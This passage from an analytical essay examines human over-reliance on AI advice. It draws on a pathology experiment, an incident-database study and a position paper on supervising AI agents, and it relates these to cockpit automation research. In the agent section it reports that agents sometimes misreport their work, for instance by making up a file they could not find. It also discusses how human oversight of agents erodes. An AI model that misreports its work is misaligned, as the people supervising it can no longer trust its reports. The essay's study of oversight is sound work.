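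Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many of these remedies are awkward because people often use AI to save work. Making them do a task without it, or think slowly about each answer, takes away some of that benefit. Moray and Inagaki raised the question of how much checking is worth the effort when they wrote about complacency, and neither the Act nor the Safety Report gives a figure.

### Do studies of AI advice show what people checked?

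The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had to estimate the share of tumour cells by number, which is hard because some kinds of cell are much larger than others. Each expert judged 20 tissue images without AI, then judged the same 20 at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the experts' estimates were from the true figure, and how often they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

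| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements abandoned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI helped overall, and the time limit didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often. When experts did abandon a correct judgement, their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, though this comparison is based on only 19 cases in each condition.

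An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. If the true figure is 22%, an expert who says 24% alone and 26% after seeing the AI's 30% counts as having abandoned a correct judgement, though she moved only two points. She might have moved that far without advice, since two estimates of the same image often differ. The experiment had no second round without AI, so it can't show how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

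On average, the experts' final estimates gave slightly more weight to their own earlier judgement (0.55) than to the AI's (0.44). *Stuck on Suggestions* calls this anchoring, but it also cites research suggesting that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. The experts still moved towards the AI's advice when it was poor, but they moved less, so they evidently weren't accepting it blindly.

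The experts relied on the AI more when they had only ten seconds. They may have had no time to check its estimate, or no time to work out why it differed from theirs. Or they may have sensibly relied on it because they knew their own hurried estimates were worse. The experiment recorded their answers and confidence, but its results don't show which cells they examined. It therefore measured agreement with the advice, and can't distinguish over-reliance from difficulty in understanding the image. The screen showed which cells the AI had detected, so a future version could record whether experts zoomed in on them and then ask which ones they thought were tumour cells. That would let researchers distinguish the two problems, as has been proposed for pilots using eye movements and questions.

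In a much larger experiment, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort fits Mosier and Skitka's idea that people use a machine's answer to save themselves work. But someone may see that a label is wrong and leave it because fixing it is tedious, in which case she has understood the problem and isn't relying on the machine. To identify these people, the researchers would need to ask participants which labels they believed.

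Incident reports have a different weakness. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, had three language models read 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and mark those that involved over-reliance. An incident counted only if all three models agreed, and one researcher checked some of the ratings. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, while their share of all incidents was sustained.

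The models were used to find cases in which people had relied on AI without "adequate" verification or supervision. That judgment depends on how much checking would have been adequate, and the models made it from accounts of events that had already gone wrong. Human investigators in that position are prone to hindsight bias, and there is no obvious reason to expect better of a model trained on human writing. The count is useful evidence that people often act on wrong output, but weak evidence about why they do.

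Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Looking up a case is quick, so by almost any standard the lawyers checked too little. But if they didn't know that a language model can invent a case, they had no more reason to look it up than to check that a library book was genuine. Too little checking fits the automation-bias account, and not knowing about the risk fits the sensemaking account, but the brief would be the same in either case.

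### Does supervising AI make people worse at it?

AI agents are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. This is a position paper that brings together other people's evidence and reports no new experiment.

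Mitchell and colleagues begin by arguing that someone has to watch an agent while it works, because it can do something irreversible before anyone reads its final report, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. That person is usually the user, who approves the agent's requests one by one. After a long run of requests, she stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. This part of the argument belongs to the attention account, and they support it with research on automation bias and complacency.

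A user may struggle to understand what an agent is doing because it produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them. She may also have no practical way to find out why it changed course. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the data/frame model, the plan gives the developer a frame, and she then interprets the agent's work as the plan being carried out.

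Agents can also misreport their work, for instance by making up a file they couldn't find. A supervisor who checks the agent's summary is in the same position as the Royal Majesty's officers, whose map agreed with their GPS because it used the same bad data. Closer attention to the summary wouldn't help her. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of what the agent did. The log provides independent evidence, which the officers could have got from their second receiver.

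All this makes supervision difficult, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors also get worse at it. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although she still has to take over in the hardest cases. The training manager in Wiener and Curry's paper saw something similar in pilots who left the L-1011.

The best evidence for lost skill in people who use AI may be a study that Bengio and colleagues describe. Three months after clinicians began using AI to help detect tumours, their ability to detect them without it had fallen by 6%. They may have lost some skill, or they may have become used to a machine prompting them where to look. Practice without the AI might help in either case, but if they were missing the prompts, they might recover within days.

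Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, as well as developers' complaints that reviewing an agent's work is stultifying. Neither shows that people become worse supervisors. Someone who has a model write her essay is handing over the task rather than supervising it, and a bored reviewer may be just as capable after rest. Tiredness and lost skill need different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks for the first and regular work without AI for the second.

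Lost skill fits the sensemaking account better than it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which leaves out gaps in knowledge. A developer who has forgotten how a program works can read every line of a change and still miss the mistake. But complacency may have caused her gap in knowledge, if she forgot how the program works because she spent a year approving changes without reading them.

The most original part of the argument is a feedback loop. Companies commonly use people's feedback to train and evaluate their models. If a tired user approves whatever is fluent, her approvals reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model produces more of them, which makes careless approval even easier. Neither account of the cockpit includes this loop, because an autopilot doesn't learn from the pilot's inattention. The idea of a joint cognitive system describes the loop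 better, because although it begins with one person's attention, studying her alone wouldn't reveal the whole cause.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they don't cite a case in which anyone has measured it from beginning to end. They suggest looking for it by checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Students in the life-support experiments checked more thoroughly after an early failure. People may adapt well to mistakes they discover, such as one that makes a program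 crash at once, and badly to those that stay hidden.

One proposed remedy is for an organisation to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them, which would make some hidden mistakes visible. Thackray and Touchstone had a similar idea for studying real work. Planted errors might also help by letting people experience a failure. But the catch rate would need careful interpretation, because even the flower packer who checked her cold store at the best possible interval missed three-quarters of the psychologist's planted failures.

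Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. This could reveal fading attention, but a supervisor who has learned where an agent usually goes wrong would also get faster. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that it can stop working once people know what it measures. For example, supervisors who know they are being timed can leave a review open without reading it.

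### How does this differ from a cockpit?

Checking an AI system's work often takes far more effort than checking an instrument. A pilot can read the airspeed in a second and knows what it should be. A long report or a piece of code may have no single correct version to compare it with, and reviewing it properly can take longer than the user meant to spend on the whole task. Under the formula for the flower packer, a check that takes 100 times as much effort should happen a tenth as often, if nothing else changes. Much of what looks like complacency towards AI could therefore be a reasonable response to how hard the work is to check.

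But the formula assumes that losses build up gradually, as when flowers spoil. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the harm is immediate and a later check may be useless. This favours concentrating human checks on the few actions that can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, and that a program check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Fewer requests might also reduce approval fatigue, so the remedy makes sense under either explanation.

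AI systems also change in ways that make experience less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues write that generative AI can have capabilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, along with new ways of failing, and that agents may be improving too quickly for people to adapt. They don't measure how often these changes catch users unprepared. But in an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, experience of missed alarms made people more careful about alarms but not about wrong diagnoses. A user who has learned to look for an old model's typical mistakes may similarly be unprepared for a new model's.

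Finally, many people who supervise AI have had little preparation for it. Even the students in the life-support simulation had to train and pass a test first. Someone who opens a chatbot typically gets a one-line warning that it can make mistakes and that she should check its answers, with no description of what a mistake would look like.

Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The AI Act requires trained and competent overseers only for high-risk systems, which the European Commission estimated at 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market, so the requirement won't cover most such cases. The developer usually supervises the agent herself, and reading the code more slowly won't help her recognize an unsafe line if she has never learned what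 safe code looks like in that language.
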